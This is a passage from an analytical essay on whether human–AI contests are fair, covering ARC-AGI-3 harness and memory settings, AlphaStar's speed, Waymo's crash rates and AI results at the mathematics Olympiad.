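OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the private reasoning and replaced the deletion with "compaction", in which the model summarizes the older part of the conversation when space runs out. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it generated about a sixth as much text. The drop in text makes sense because the model no longer had to work out the game again before each move. OpenAI did not publish a score with only one setting changed, so the result doesn't show how much each change contributed.

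Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he still ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general settings that "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and that any customer can use. He admitted that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if ARC Prize clearly reported the settings and the cost.

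The Decoder's headline comparison, 38.3% for Sol against 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, seems to mix scores from two different sets of games. Sol's score came from the public games, while Opus 5's seems to have come from the semi-private ones, because The Decoder describes it as quadrupling the record, which was Sol's 7.8% on that set. With the official harness, Sol had done considerably better on the public games than on the semi-private ones. If the new settings helped in the same proportion on both sets, Sol would have scored about 22% on the semi-private games, below Opus 5.

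This is only a rough estimate because it is unclear which of the two sets is harder. ARC Prize describes the private games as much harder in its paper, but states in its current testing policy that the public games are harder than the semi-private set.

### One model, two scores

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize ran it on the semi-private games with two harnesses. With the standard harness, which is the same for every company, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses the company's own memory features, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction.

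| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
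| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Better memory also made the runs cheaper and faster. In games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) and took less than a third of the time. The 99.9% run still cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus the $5 bonus for each one they solved.

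In the standard results, Astra unexpectedly scored higher with its reasoning switched off (35.2%) than with reasoning set to low (17.5%), which fits OpenAI's explanation. A model that can't reason in private may reason in its visible reply instead, and the harness keeps that reply but discards private reasoning. ARC Prize's policy is to run each setting only once, so the difference could also be chance.

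The same row suggests that preserving private reasoning doesn't fully explain the Provider Adapter's effect. With reasoning switched off, Astra should have had no private thoughts to preserve, yet the adapter still raised its score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Most of that gain presumably came from better handling of the game's history. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that 96.7% is 34 points higher than Astra's best score in the standard harness, which it achieved at maximum reasoning effort.

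With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The benchmark score doesn't reflect most of this lead, because a model gets no extra credit once it uses about 13% fewer actions than people. Some of the lead may also come from how ARC Prize paid and timed its testers, but that alone probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

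OpenAI's mismatched comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% spread widely, and Constantin admits that TNW's launch coverage repeated it. Only 55 points of the 92-point difference remain when both models use the standard harness. The other 37 came from changing Astra's harness, though a reader would naturally take the whole difference as improvement from one model to the next.

That division depends on the order of the steps. If ARC Prize had first given Sol the better memory, Sol's score would have risen too, perhaps to between 20% and 40%, judging by OpenAI's July results. With both models using the Provider Adapter, Astra would then have led by 60 to 80 points. So the published comparison exaggerated the improvement, but Astra was far better than Sol on any reasonable comparison.

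ARC Prize has since made it a general rule to use two harnesses. According to its *Official Testing Policy*, the two are used to answer different questions, so ARC Prize reports their scores separately and labels each one. It also publishes a replay of every game.

The gap between the harnesses has persisted in newer models. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the following figures from ARC Prize's results in December:

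| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 points |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%. When models use their own memory features, the best ones score so close to the maximum that ARC-AGI-3 can hardly rank them. The standard harness still separates them by a wide margin, which is a good practical reason to keep it. But it partly measures how well a model writes notes to itself, and a model that does this better may not be better at learning games.

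Much smaller systems also do well if they have a way to remember. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry to ARC Prize's competition that ran an open model on a single graphics card without internet access and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. The agent saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files that remained available when its conversation grew too long. Frieder credits the result to many design choices working together, of which memory was only one.

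### Handicaps and advantages

Letting a model keep its memory changes its score, but the change doesn't show whether the comparison with people is more or less fair. A harness, the software around a model, can remove a handicap by giving the model something that ARC-AGI-3's human testers already had, and can also add an advantage by giving it something they lacked.

| What a harness may provide | Did the human testers have it? | Effect on the comparison with people |
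| --- | --- | --- |
| The player's own thoughts from earlier moves | Yes | Removes a handicap |
| The gist of what happened earlier in the game | Yes | Removes a handicap |
| An exact copy of earlier screens | No | Adds an advantage |
| A way to write and run code | No | Adds an advantage |
| A strategy that someone designed for such games | No | Adds an advantage |

GPT-5.6 Sol's results on the public games show how much scores depend on memory and surrounding software. It scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two memory settings, still below the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average tester. It scored 95.35% with Schema, a harness that Zeng, Wang and colleagues built to make models "play like physicists" and describe in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026). With Schema, the model writes a program that simulates the game,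 tests the program's predictions against what happens, and uses the program to plan.

Zeng and colleagues also reran the games on which Sol had scored below 80, allowing more reasoning, and kept the better result, so the 95.35% score is somewhat inflated. But this explains little of the difference from 38.3%. Sol lost to the average person when it had a human-like memory and won easily when it had code and a designed method. Only the first result compares Sol with people on similar terms.

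Astra reached 99.9% without being given a code interpreter or a strategy for such games, using only its own reasoning and summaries of its earlier play. With the standard harness it scored 62.7%, still above the estimated human average, though that estimate comes from the public games. The choice of harness therefore matters little to the claim that Astra beats the average tester, but it does matter to the claim that Astra is more efficient than the median successful player.

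ARC Prize never took memory away from people, which is the strongest reason to count it as something every player has. Its policy is to test humans and AI by the same procedure, so that nobody benefits from extra information or context. In April it also stated that neither side had an informational advantage, because both got the same prompt and list of actions. This was true at the start of a game, but by the tenth move the person remembered their thinking from the previous nine, while a model like Sol had a list of moves and a few brief notes.

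A person who learned games well while on a drug that wiped out their thoughts every few seconds would be very impressive, but one who did badly might still be an ordinary learner.

ARC Prize reasonably replies that the standard harness doesn't prevent a model from remembering. The original prompt included the sentence "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn," so a model could write down everything it needed to keep. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games this way. Astra's dense notes and Fable 5.2's 81.2% show that models can do this quite well. On this view, Sol failed because it didn't use the memory it had.

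But the prompt did not mention that private reasoning would disappear. People usually write things down only when they expect to forget them. OpenAI had trained its models in conversations where earlier reasoning stayed available, so they had little need to develop that habit. A very capable model might notice the loss and adapt, and it is useful to know which models do. But human testers did not have to do this, so a model's failure to adapt is weak evidence of whether it learns games as well as people do.

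A better objection to the Provider Adapter is that a model's memory is too good. A model that keeps its reasoning keeps the exact words, and it can look at dozens of earlier screens cell by cell. Human testers had no scratch pad and could remember only roughly what they had seen. Like the text map in Gemini's Pokémon harness, an exact record supplies some things that people forget.

This is right, but the effect is probably modest. The median successful human attempt took about eight minutes, and people don't forget much that matters in eight minutes of concentrated play. The official harness also showed models exact copies of recent screens, so having an exact record doesn't explain most of the gap between the two scores. ARC Prize could measure the effect by giving new testers a notepad and a scrollable record of their earlier moves. If they needed about as many actions as the original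 testers, the exact record would hardly matter.

Whether a setting removes a handicap also depends on the opponent. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning, it removed a handicap Sol had against people. Against Claude, the change may have removed a handicap or given Sol an advantage. According to The Decoder, the main point of dispute was whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older interface that lacked features Claude's interface already offered. If it had, the harness was unfair to OpenAI even for comparing models, although ARC Prize had chosen a common format to be fair to everyone.

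momom2 takes a much broader view, and compares the ban on harnesses to forbidding models to reason step by step on ARC-AGI-1. There is something to this. Step-by-step reasoning also began as a technique that outsiders applied to a model, and developers later built it in. ARC Prize itself predicted that the best ideas from harnesses would end up inside the models in the same way. But the comparison works better for memory than for Schema. A model that reasons step by step chooses its own steps, whereas Schema's designers decided in advance that the model should approach every game by writing a simulator.

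Chollet's distinction between general and custom-built software can be hard to apply. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a result on 25 games with a general toolkit for building agents. The agent kept a log of its play and wrote 734 scripts itself, so it seems to have done what Chollet said an AGI should do. But the setup relied on a method called PRO-LONG, from a research team that had helped ARC Prize test the benchmark before launch, so ARC-AGI-3 had some influence on how the toolkit was used.

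### The harness people carry with them

People bring eyesight as well as memory to the game, though neither is listed as a tool. In the Hacker News thread, a commenter called causal wrote that eyesight "feels like a 'harness' that humans get to use and LLMs do not". The human testers looked at coloured shapes on a screen, while the models received each screen as thousands of numbers in a text file. The commenter suspected that people would also score 0% if they had to play from those files.

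That seems close to the truth. People recognize a moving object or a symmetrical pattern at a glance because the visual system does most of the processing before they start to think about it. Someone who had to find the same pattern in 4,096 numbers would have to work slowly on paper. Another commenter, scotty79, compared it to transcribing speech from a list of air pressure readings, when the human ear separates sound into frequencies before the brain hears any words.

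Chollet jokingly replied that he was all for equal conditions, so perhaps ARC Prize should test only robots that came to the testing centre and used the keyboard, mouse and screen like everyone else. He added that this would make the benchmark several orders of magnitude harder for AI.

The joke has a point, since the text format means models don't have to see a screen or move a mouse. It also makes them more precise, because a model can read that a button is in column 39 while a person has to judge by eye. But the joke doesn't answer causal, who replied that robots would give people an even bigger advantage. The possibility of a harder test for machines doesn't show that the existing one was equal. Chollet's proposal would give both sides the same equipment, while causal wanted each side to get the game in a form it could readily understand.

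Later results made the disagreement less important. OpenAI's July runs still sent the model text, yet restoring its memory nearly tripled its score. ARC Prize describes its two harnesses for Astra as differing in memory but mentions no difference in what the model sees, and Astra scored 99.9% with one of them. The format may have lowered weaker models' scores in March, but it did not keep a stronger model from beating the human baseline.

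## Whether an advantage people lack should count against a win

With its memory features switched on, GPT-6 Astra could reread its own reasoning word for word while it played ARC-AGI-3. No human tester could do that. Some readers will think less of the win because of this. Others will answer that perfect recall is part of what makes the system useful, and that the system will still have it after the test. Both arguments are reasonable, but the first may be about whether the contest was fair to humans and the second about how useful the system is.

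### The case for discounting a win

Critics seldom spell out their argument in full. It usually goes something like this:

1. The purpose of the contest was to show that the system has some ability.
2. The system had an advantage that people lacked.
3. The advantage could have produced the win without the ability.
4. Therefore the win is weak evidence that the system has the ability.

The online essay *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress* applies this argument to AlphaStar, with strategic judgment as the ability and fast, exact control of units as the advantage. (RL is reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error.) Its author calls the unit control fantastic, but thinks AlphaStar didn't really do the strategy part of a strategy game, because its play looked neither creative nor very responsive to what opponents did.

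The first premise depends on what the contest was for, which isn't always clear. ARC Prize stated its purpose when it released its human data, writing that "AGI is here when a system can learn like a human." The purpose of the StarCraft contests is less clear. According to Korzekwa, researchers chose StarCraft II mostly because it was popular and difficult for AI. The game demands planning, speed and divided attention, and fast players have always beaten slower ones. Someone who thinks StarCraft is mainly a test of quick control can reject the premise, because on that view AlphaStar won with the ability the game tests.

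The second premise is usually easier to check, though a system may have an advantage and never use it, as Deep Blue's designers said of their preparation for Kasparov. People may also have an advantage that offsets the machine's, as when *Jeopardy!* contestants timed the buzzer by listening to the host.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which could mean either that the advantage was enough to win by itself or only that it made up for a lack of ability.

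### Fast programs that lost

Defenders of AlphaStar point out that earlier StarCraft programs had no speed limit and still lost to professionals. In 2017 Song Byung-gu, one of the world's best players, beat four programs 4–0 at Sejong University in Seoul, in what *Humans Are Still Better Than AI at StarCraft* (Kim and Lee, 2017) called the first contest between AI systems and professional players. He needed 27 minutes in total, according to the BBC's *Human trounces AI bots at StarCraft video game*. One of the programs, from Norway, made 19,000 actions a minute, while top players reach about 600. Song called some of the programs' reactions "stunning" but thought they lost because they were too cautious.

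This is good evidence that speed alone doesn't beat a professional. It is somewhat limited because the match used the original StarCraft, not StarCraft II, and a raw count of actions doesn't show how many were useful. But simple StarCraft II programs also lost despite superhuman control of their units.

AlphaStar's wins don't show that it had better strategy than the people it beat. If the winner of a game is the side with the higher total of two scores, one for strategy and one for speed, a side with a lower strategy score can still win by being fast enough.

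| Player | Strategy | Speed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Professional | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Old program | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| New program | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| New program at human speed | 6 | 5 | 11 |

The old program loses, so speed isn't enough by itself. The new program wins with much weaker strategy than the professional's, and would lose without its speed. A program with a speed of 10 needs more than 5 for strategy to beat this opponent, so the win shows that the new program's strategy is above 5, but not that it is better than the professional's.

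The more often an advantage would let a less able system win, the more it weakens a win as evidence of skill. Suppose an observer initially thinks a program's strategy is equally likely to be professional or merely decent. With its speed advantage, the program would win 95% of games if its strategy is professional and 80% if it is decent. A win would then raise the observer's probability that the strategy is professional from 50% to only 54%. At equal speed, the program might win 50% of games with a professional strategy and 5% with a decent one, so a win would raise the probability to 91%. Even five straight wins with the speed advantage would raise the probability to only 70%, if the games are independent.

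AlphaStar's development also suggests that its interface alone wasn't enough to beat a professional. DeepMind (2019) reported that its first agent, which had only learned to imitate human games, beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent 95% of the time. DeepMind rated that opponent at around the level of a human in the gold league, far below a professional. AlphaStar needed much more training before it played MaNa. But training also teaches a program to make better use of its speed, so the improvement may not have come only from better strategy.

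The conclusion of the discounting argument is only that the evidence is weak, but people often infer that the system lacks the ability. AlphaStar might have been an excellent strategist in December 2018, even though the matches were a poor test of that.

### What the system can do in the world

Critics complained that AlphaStar was too efficient at controlling many units at once. Canaan and colleagues report a reply by Haomiao Huang, who wrote about the matches in 2019. Huang argued that DeepMind does this research to develop techniques for complex real-world problems, so it is good that the agent found a strategy that exploits its advantages so fully. Canaan and colleagues partly agree, since they accept that such advantages can be desirable outside games.

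The argument against discounting such a win is that the system will have the same speed, memory and sensors when people use it outside the test. If an experimenter removes them, the score describes a system that nobody will use. Similarly, a warehouse manager considering a forklift doesn't test it only on loads that a person can lift.

This argument is strong for advantages that belong to the system, but other advantages belong to the test and would not carry over to real use. AlphaStar's complete list of visible units came from the game's software. A program that directed real ambulances would have to learn their positions from radios and satellite signals, with delays and errors. AlphaStar could also practise for up to 200 years because the practice game was identical to the one used in the contest, whereas a simulated city never quite matches the real city. Huang's defence therefore works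 better for AlphaStar's speed than for its view of the map. Speed would also help less in a job where the program has to wait for an ambulance to turn around.

Huang is right that it is useful for a program to be able to discover what its advantages are good for. But if fast fighting wins most games, training does little to teach a program anything else. TLO's remarks about the early AlphaStar suggest that this happened, and such narrow learning would matter in any real-world problem that speed doesn't solve.

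### Driverless cars

Driving is the clearest case in which people accept a machine's advantages. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its cars never tire, and they monitor every direction at once with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo counts 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That rate is 82% lower, or about 841 fewer crashes over the same distance.

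The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research organization, independently reached a similar result. Its researchers read the crash reports that companies filed from 2021 to 2024 and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the rate for Waymo's driverless cars was 68% lower than the human rate for all such crashes and 81% lower for those with injuries. The cars had driven only about 50 million miles by then and had 64 such crashes.

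Few people call Waymo's extra sensors cheating. IIHS's president, David Harkey, partly attributed the cars' better safety record to human weaknesses, saying that drivers "can be impaired or drowsy or suffer lapses in attention". Eric Teoh, who led the study, told Claims Journal, in *Waymos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), that the cars don't get distracted or drunk. When Kasparov mentioned fear and the need for rest after playing Deep Blue, he was describing an inequality in the match, but on the road the same kind of difference is a reason to want the machine.

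This is probably because driving to work isn't a game in Bernard Suits's sense, since nobody does it to overcome the obstacle of having only two eyes. A pedestrian is equally safe whether a driver or a lidar unit detects them. But the purpose of a race for human drivers is to overcome such obstacles, so the other entrants would have good reason to object to a car that steers itself by lidar.

People do dispute the fairness of the crash comparison, but mostly on other grounds, such as how crashes are counted. Companies have to report very small bumps, while people leave about a third of injury crashes unreported. Waymo raised the human injury rate to allow for this. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower, instead of 82%. Waymo also weighted the human figures towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most,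 and left out freeways. It could not adjust for the time of day, and none of its cities had much snow.

Another dispute is about the human baseline, which includes people who were drunk, half asleep or looking at their phones. The headline of Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) calls this bar "way too low". Waymo answers that it wants to measure the effect of its cars on the status quo, which includes drunk drivers. In other research it compares its cars with a model of a driver who is unimpaired and already looking at the danger. Nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover, so Waymo can't calculate a real crash rate for them.

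A rough calculation suggests that Waymo's lower injury-crash rate isn't entirely due to drunk and distracted drivers raising the human average. If sober, attentive drivers cover 90% of the miles, they would match Waymo's rate only if they were involved in 16% of the injury crashes. That seems unlikely, especially since the count includes crashes that were someone else's fault.

Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the human rate. For rear-end crashes the numbers were 88 and 169. The IIHS study, *Rise of the machines*, found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, while other vehicles ran into them 40% less often. Waymo's lead was thus larger in the crashes that depended most on its own cars' behaviour. The figures don't show whether better sensors, constant attention or more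 cautious driving prevented the crashes. A city deciding whether to allow the cars doesn't need to know that, but an engineer who wants to save money by leaving out the lidar would need an ablation, which tests the system without it.

### Which advantages to allow

The two sides often have different questions in mind, and the same win can be convincing evidence on one question and nearly useless on another. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI researchers tend to test whether a system can do a task in place of a person, and to treat this as the only question worth asking. Burnham (2026), in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, likewise writes that a good benchmark tests more than whether AI can do a specific task. Disputes over human–AI contests mostly involve four questions.

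If a contest is meant to test whether the system makes better decisions, both sides should have about the same information and the same ability to act on it. An organizer should remove AlphaStar's full view and perfect aim because they obscure that comparison. Deep Blue's ability to examine millions of positions can stay, because that is how it decides. This is roughly the black-box standard that Justesen and colleagues proposed.

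If a contest is meant to show whether a system could replace people at work, the system should have every sensor, tool and data source it would have on the job, and the people should have theirs. Cost also matters, because, as Canaan and colleagues point out, replacing a person is impractical if the machine costs several times as much. Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 cost roughly 20 times as much per game as a human tester, so it would have been a poor replacement for the testers even though it played better.

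Even a realistic solo test may mislead if a person will work alongside the system. Kulveit and colleagues cite research by Bansal and colleagues in which making an AI more accurate could make the team worse, because people found it harder to predict when a complex model would be wrong. Kulveit and colleagues would still keep solo tests, which they say are absolutely necessary for some systems, such as driverless cars.

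A test of whether a model is dangerous should allow almost any advantage, including internet access, the best available harness and human help, because someone who wants to misuse the model has no reason to give these up. Kulveit and colleagues note that tests of whether a model could help someone design a biological weapon are in effect tests of a person and an AI together, and that testing the AI alone would greatly underestimate the risk. The main thing to exclude is help that wouldn't exist outside the test, such as a leaked answer key.

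If general intelligence means coping with unfamiliar problems, the most important advantages to remove when testing for it are practice on close copies of the test and strategies that human designers wrote for the test. The system should keep ordinary memory during the task, because people have it too. Speed matters little unless the task has a time limit. The system also needs to do well on many different tasks.

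The Schema harness has a built-in method for ARC-AGI-3 games, and whether that help should count against a win can depend on what the win is meant to show. A company that needed such games solved would welcome the help, and someone assessing danger should assume that others could supply it. For a claim of general intelligence, the help is a serious problem, because the harness's designers did some of the thinking.

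The Decoder reports that OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about how to test models on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI holds that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model, while ARC Prize wants standard conditions so that it can compare models fairly. OpenAI is right that no score reflects the model alone, but which setup to use depends on what people want to know.

### Moving the goalposts

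Defenders of a win often accuse its critics of moving the goalposts, or changing the standard after the machine has met it. The accusation is fair for some objections, but others are legitimate refinements. To tell them apart, it helps to ask whether the critic stated their standard beforehand, whether it follows from the purpose of the test, and whether they would accept a win that met it.

The complaint that Deep Blue won by "brute force" passes the first check, because people were already distinguishing human-like learning from faster calculation before a chess program beat Kasparov. In the early 1990s, IBM's backgammon program TD-Gammon lost a 40-game series to a former world champion by a single point. Canaan and colleagues quote an analyst named Woolsey, who called TD-Gammon "smart" because it learned much as people do, and chess programs "dumb" because they merely calculated faster.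 The complaint also follows from the contest's purpose if that purpose was to study human-like thinking, but not if it was to find the better chess player.

Some critics judge a machine by how human its moves look, without saying what would count as success. Canaan and colleagues describe a Weekly Standard article that dismissed Deep Blue's play in one game as mere calculation, then found brilliance and creativity in the next, although the machine and its method were the same.

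AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol raised a similar problem. The program had calculated that a person would almost never play it.

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos called the move creative, while Jerry Kaplan, another expert, credited clever programming. If programmers get the credit for every good move, no program could ever show creativity, so Kaplan needs to explain what would change his mind.

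Objections to AlphaStar's speed are mostly valid. DeepMind had capped the speed before the matches, so it and its critics agreed in advance that the speed should be roughly human, and the critics argued that the cap had failed. Korzekwa mentions observers who would be impressed only by a win at less than human speed. Their standard is stricter than equality, but it suits a test of strategy, and they have said what they would accept. Winning would still be possible with a limit at the low end of the human range, since at least one professional in Korzekwa's sample won at that speed.

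Critics would be changing the standard after the fact if they responded to an AI's win by asking it to use a mouse, and then to be limited to human eyesight. Each demand is reasonable for some purposes, but a critic who wants all of them should say so at the start.

Stating a condition beforehand is probably the least important of the checks, because people can't foresee every flaw in a test. OpenAI's model had already done badly on ARC-AGI-3 when the company complained that the harness discarded private reasoning, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score. The complaint was still good, since people keep their thoughts from one move to the next. Late objections, including those developers make to explain a loss, deserve more suspicion but can be correct.

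When ARC Prize released its human data in spring 2026, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." In September Astra beat the human baseline on almost every level, and ARC Prize declined to call it AGI. The two positions are consistent, though they look like moving the goalposts. Machines that learn some simple games much worse than people do don't yet have general intelligence, but machines that learn those games better may still fail at other things. ARC Prize did invite the confusion by presenting a gap on one benchmark as proof that AGI hadn't arrived, without saying what would prove that it had.

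The charge that critics change their standards once AI meets them also tends to treat different critics as one person. If one philosopher said in 1990 that chess required intelligence, and another says in 2026 that it never did, neither has changed position. The same applies to calls for new tests, such as The Skeptic's *The Turing test is no longer fit for purpose* (2026). A critic would owe an explanation for replacing the Turing test only if they had promised to accept it as proof of intelligence.

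### What happened in the reruns

If objections were usually excuses, machines should keep winning after someone removes the disputed advantage. Developers have sometimes tried this.

| Disputed result | Objection | Rerun on more equal terms? | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Kasparov could not study its games | No | Unknown |
| Watson, 2011 | It was faster on the buzzer | No | Unknown |
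| AlphaGo, 2016 | It relied on human games | Yes, with a new version | AlphaGo Zero, which learned without them, beat the older version |
| AlphaStar, 2018 | It saw the whole map and fought too fast | Yes, with new agents | Better than 99.8% of players, but not the best professionals |
| OpenAI Five, 2019 | It read the game's data directly | No | Unknown |
| Quake III agents, 2019 | They reacted faster than people | Yes, with agents trained with a delay | Strong players won only 21% of games |
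| Gemini in Pokémon, 2025 | It had a text map and a route planner | Only with another company's later model | Claude Fable 5 finished a similar game from screenshots |
| MAI-DxO, 2025 | Doctors could not look anything up | Yes, with newer models | Its lead fell from at least 60 points to 47 |

No one tested three of the eight objections by rerunning the contest without the advantage. In four of the other five cases, the machine still did well without it. The exception is AlphaStar. Its later results were excellent, but an expert quoted in Garisto (2019) said it was "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level".

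Every rerun in the table used a new or retrained system, so the reruns can show whether machines need the advantage at all, but not whether the original win depended on it. Although the results seem to refute most of the objections, an objection could still have been right about the original system. For example, models in 2025 needed help to find their way around Pokémon, but about a year later at least one did not.

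A rerun may also resolve only part of the objection. AlphaGo Zero no longer learned from human games, but Canaan and colleagues cite Gary Marcus's reply that its designers had still built in human knowledge, including the method for searching possible moves. Giving the doctors access to books reduced MAI-DxO's lead without eliminating it, so critics were right that the original gap was too large, though any who expected the books to close it were wrong.

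The table covers only a few well-known cases, and they are a biased sample. Developers usually decide whether to hold a rerun, and they are more likely to hold and publish one they expect to win. Suppose there are 100 disputed wins, and half of them depended on an unfair advantage. If developers rerun 30 of the 50 sound wins and only 5 of the 50 unsound ones, the original win will hold up in 30 of 35 reruns, or 86%. Anyone who looked only at the reruns would conclude that critics are usually wrong, although they were right about half of the 100 wins.

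The critics were clearly right in some less famous cases. For example, Funke and colleagues trained a network to recognize closed outlines, and it beat people on the original images but not on images where the lines looked slightly different. This failure never became well known because nobody had claimed that the network was superhuman.

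## Setting the conditions before the contest

Many of these disputes began because nobody had written down beforehand what would count as a win. Forecasters have to do this, since a forecast is useless without a rule for deciding whether it came true. In 2016 AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, helped survey machine-learning researchers about when AI would reach various milestones. One was beating the best StarCraft II players at least half the time. As Korzekwa points out, the question specified an agent that receives only a video of the screen. The median respondent gave this a 50% chance by 2021.

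Someone who had predicted only that an AI would beat a StarCraft professional was right in December 2018, when AlphaStar did so. But AlphaStar's wins didn't settle whether an AI could win using the picture a human player sees, because DeepMind gave it lists of units instead, even in its later anonymous games.

The survey question required the agent to play from video but set no limit on speed, so an agent that gave thousands of perfectly aimed commands a minute would have qualified. Another milestone in the survey limited only practice, requiring a program to beat the best Go players after training on no more games than they had played.

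Vaguely worded conditions make predictions about a contest hard to interpret. In early 2019 Korzekwa asked friends and colleagues about future StarCraft agents, and most expected one to beat the best humans "without any of the current caveats" within two years. He later decided he hadn't worded his questions carefully enough to infer much from the answers. One respondent may have objected only to AlphaStar's speed, while another may also have wanted it to play from the screen.

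### The mathematics Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for school students. Contestants sit two 4.5-hour sessions of three problems each. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42. Several people have set the IMO as a milestone for AI, under different conditions.

The IMO Grand Challenge, which a group of computer scientists announced in 2019, called for a program that could win a gold medal. The program would have to receive and answer the problems in a formal language, in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It would have as much time as the students and unlimited computing power, but its developers had to release it as open-source software before the contest began. In 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold by 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem,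 by his definition usually the sixth.

In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold. People had first translated the problems into formal language by hand. The systems then computed for two to three days, according to an AFP report in Himalaya Times (2025).

The translation broke the students' rules, but the Grand Challenge would have allowed it. The extra time broke both sets of rules and probably mattered more. Timothy Gowers, a leading mathematician who helped grade the proofs, thought the program had done the essential mathematics itself, but that students would have scored higher with that much time.

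At the 2025 IMO, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a score of 35, enough for gold. Their models read the problems in ordinary language, wrote ordinary proofs and kept to the 4.5-hour sessions, which answered both objections from the year before. OpenAI said it had followed the students' rules and that three former medallists had graded each proof, while the IMO's graders marked Google's work. But the IMO's president told AFP that the organizers couldn't verify how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped. Google also disclosed that it had given its model good solutions to other problems and general hints about Olympiad problems, which students can study beforehand but can't bring into the exam.

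Whether AI had reached the milestone in 2025 depended on the wording. An AI had won gold, which Christiano had given an 8% chance. The event he had given a 4% chance had not happened, because both models failed the sixth problem. Neither result met the terms of the Grand Challenge, since the companies had not released their models and the proofs were not in formal language.

### Tao's altered exams

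The mathematician Terence Tao, himself a former gold medallist, wrote in July 2025 that people should be wary of comparing such results with one another or with the students'. He imagined a team leader who changes the format of the exam without ever solving a problem for the students. The leader might:

- give the students several days for each problem;
- rewrite the problems in a more convenient form;
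- let them use textbooks, the internet or mathematical software;
- have all six students work on the same problem together;
- steer them away from approaches that look hopeless;
- collect six answers to a problem and submit only the best;
- withdraw the team without telling anyone if it does badly.

Tao argued that a team that might not earn even a bronze medal under normal conditions could reach gold under some of these.

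A single change can have a very large effect. Suppose each of six students has a 30% chance of solving a problem, independently of the others, and the leader can recognize a correct proof. The chance that at least one of them solves it is 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%. A company can do the same with many copies of a model, and a time limit doesn't prevent this if the copies run at the same time. Tao compared heavy computation to a machine in which students live through months or years while 4.5 hours pass outside.

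When companies can withdraw silently, every published result is harder to interpret. If ten companies enter and only the three with gold medals announce their scores, the public sees a perfect record. Organizers can prevent this by requiring companies to register in advance and publishing every registered score.

Tao's argument gives a strong reason not to treat an AI's medal as equivalent to a student's. It does much less to undermine the claim that the models could solve hard new problems, because their proofs were correct regardless of how many attempts they needed. The contest format matters more for claims about how reliably a model solves such problems.

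The companies' haste made the comparison worse. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives carrying laptops around the closing party and asking the contest's graders to mark proofs on the spot. Graders normally use a confidential marking scheme, hear from the team leaders and consult one another to keep marks consistent. The coordinator adds that no formal agreement or rules governed the companies' participation. The committee of the IOI, the equivalent contest in programming, recorded the "immense backlash" to the IMO's experience as a cautionary tale in its minutes from that July (IOI, 2025). People complained mainly about a lack of transparency and advance notice, and they wanted the attention to stay on the children.

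### Full marks in 2026

The 2026 contest in Shanghai had clearer conditions. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that companies had to submit their solutions by a deadline and received the problems only after the students had finished. The Chinese company Xiaohongshu (RedNote) said that the rules forbade human intervention and that the organizers graded the solutions.

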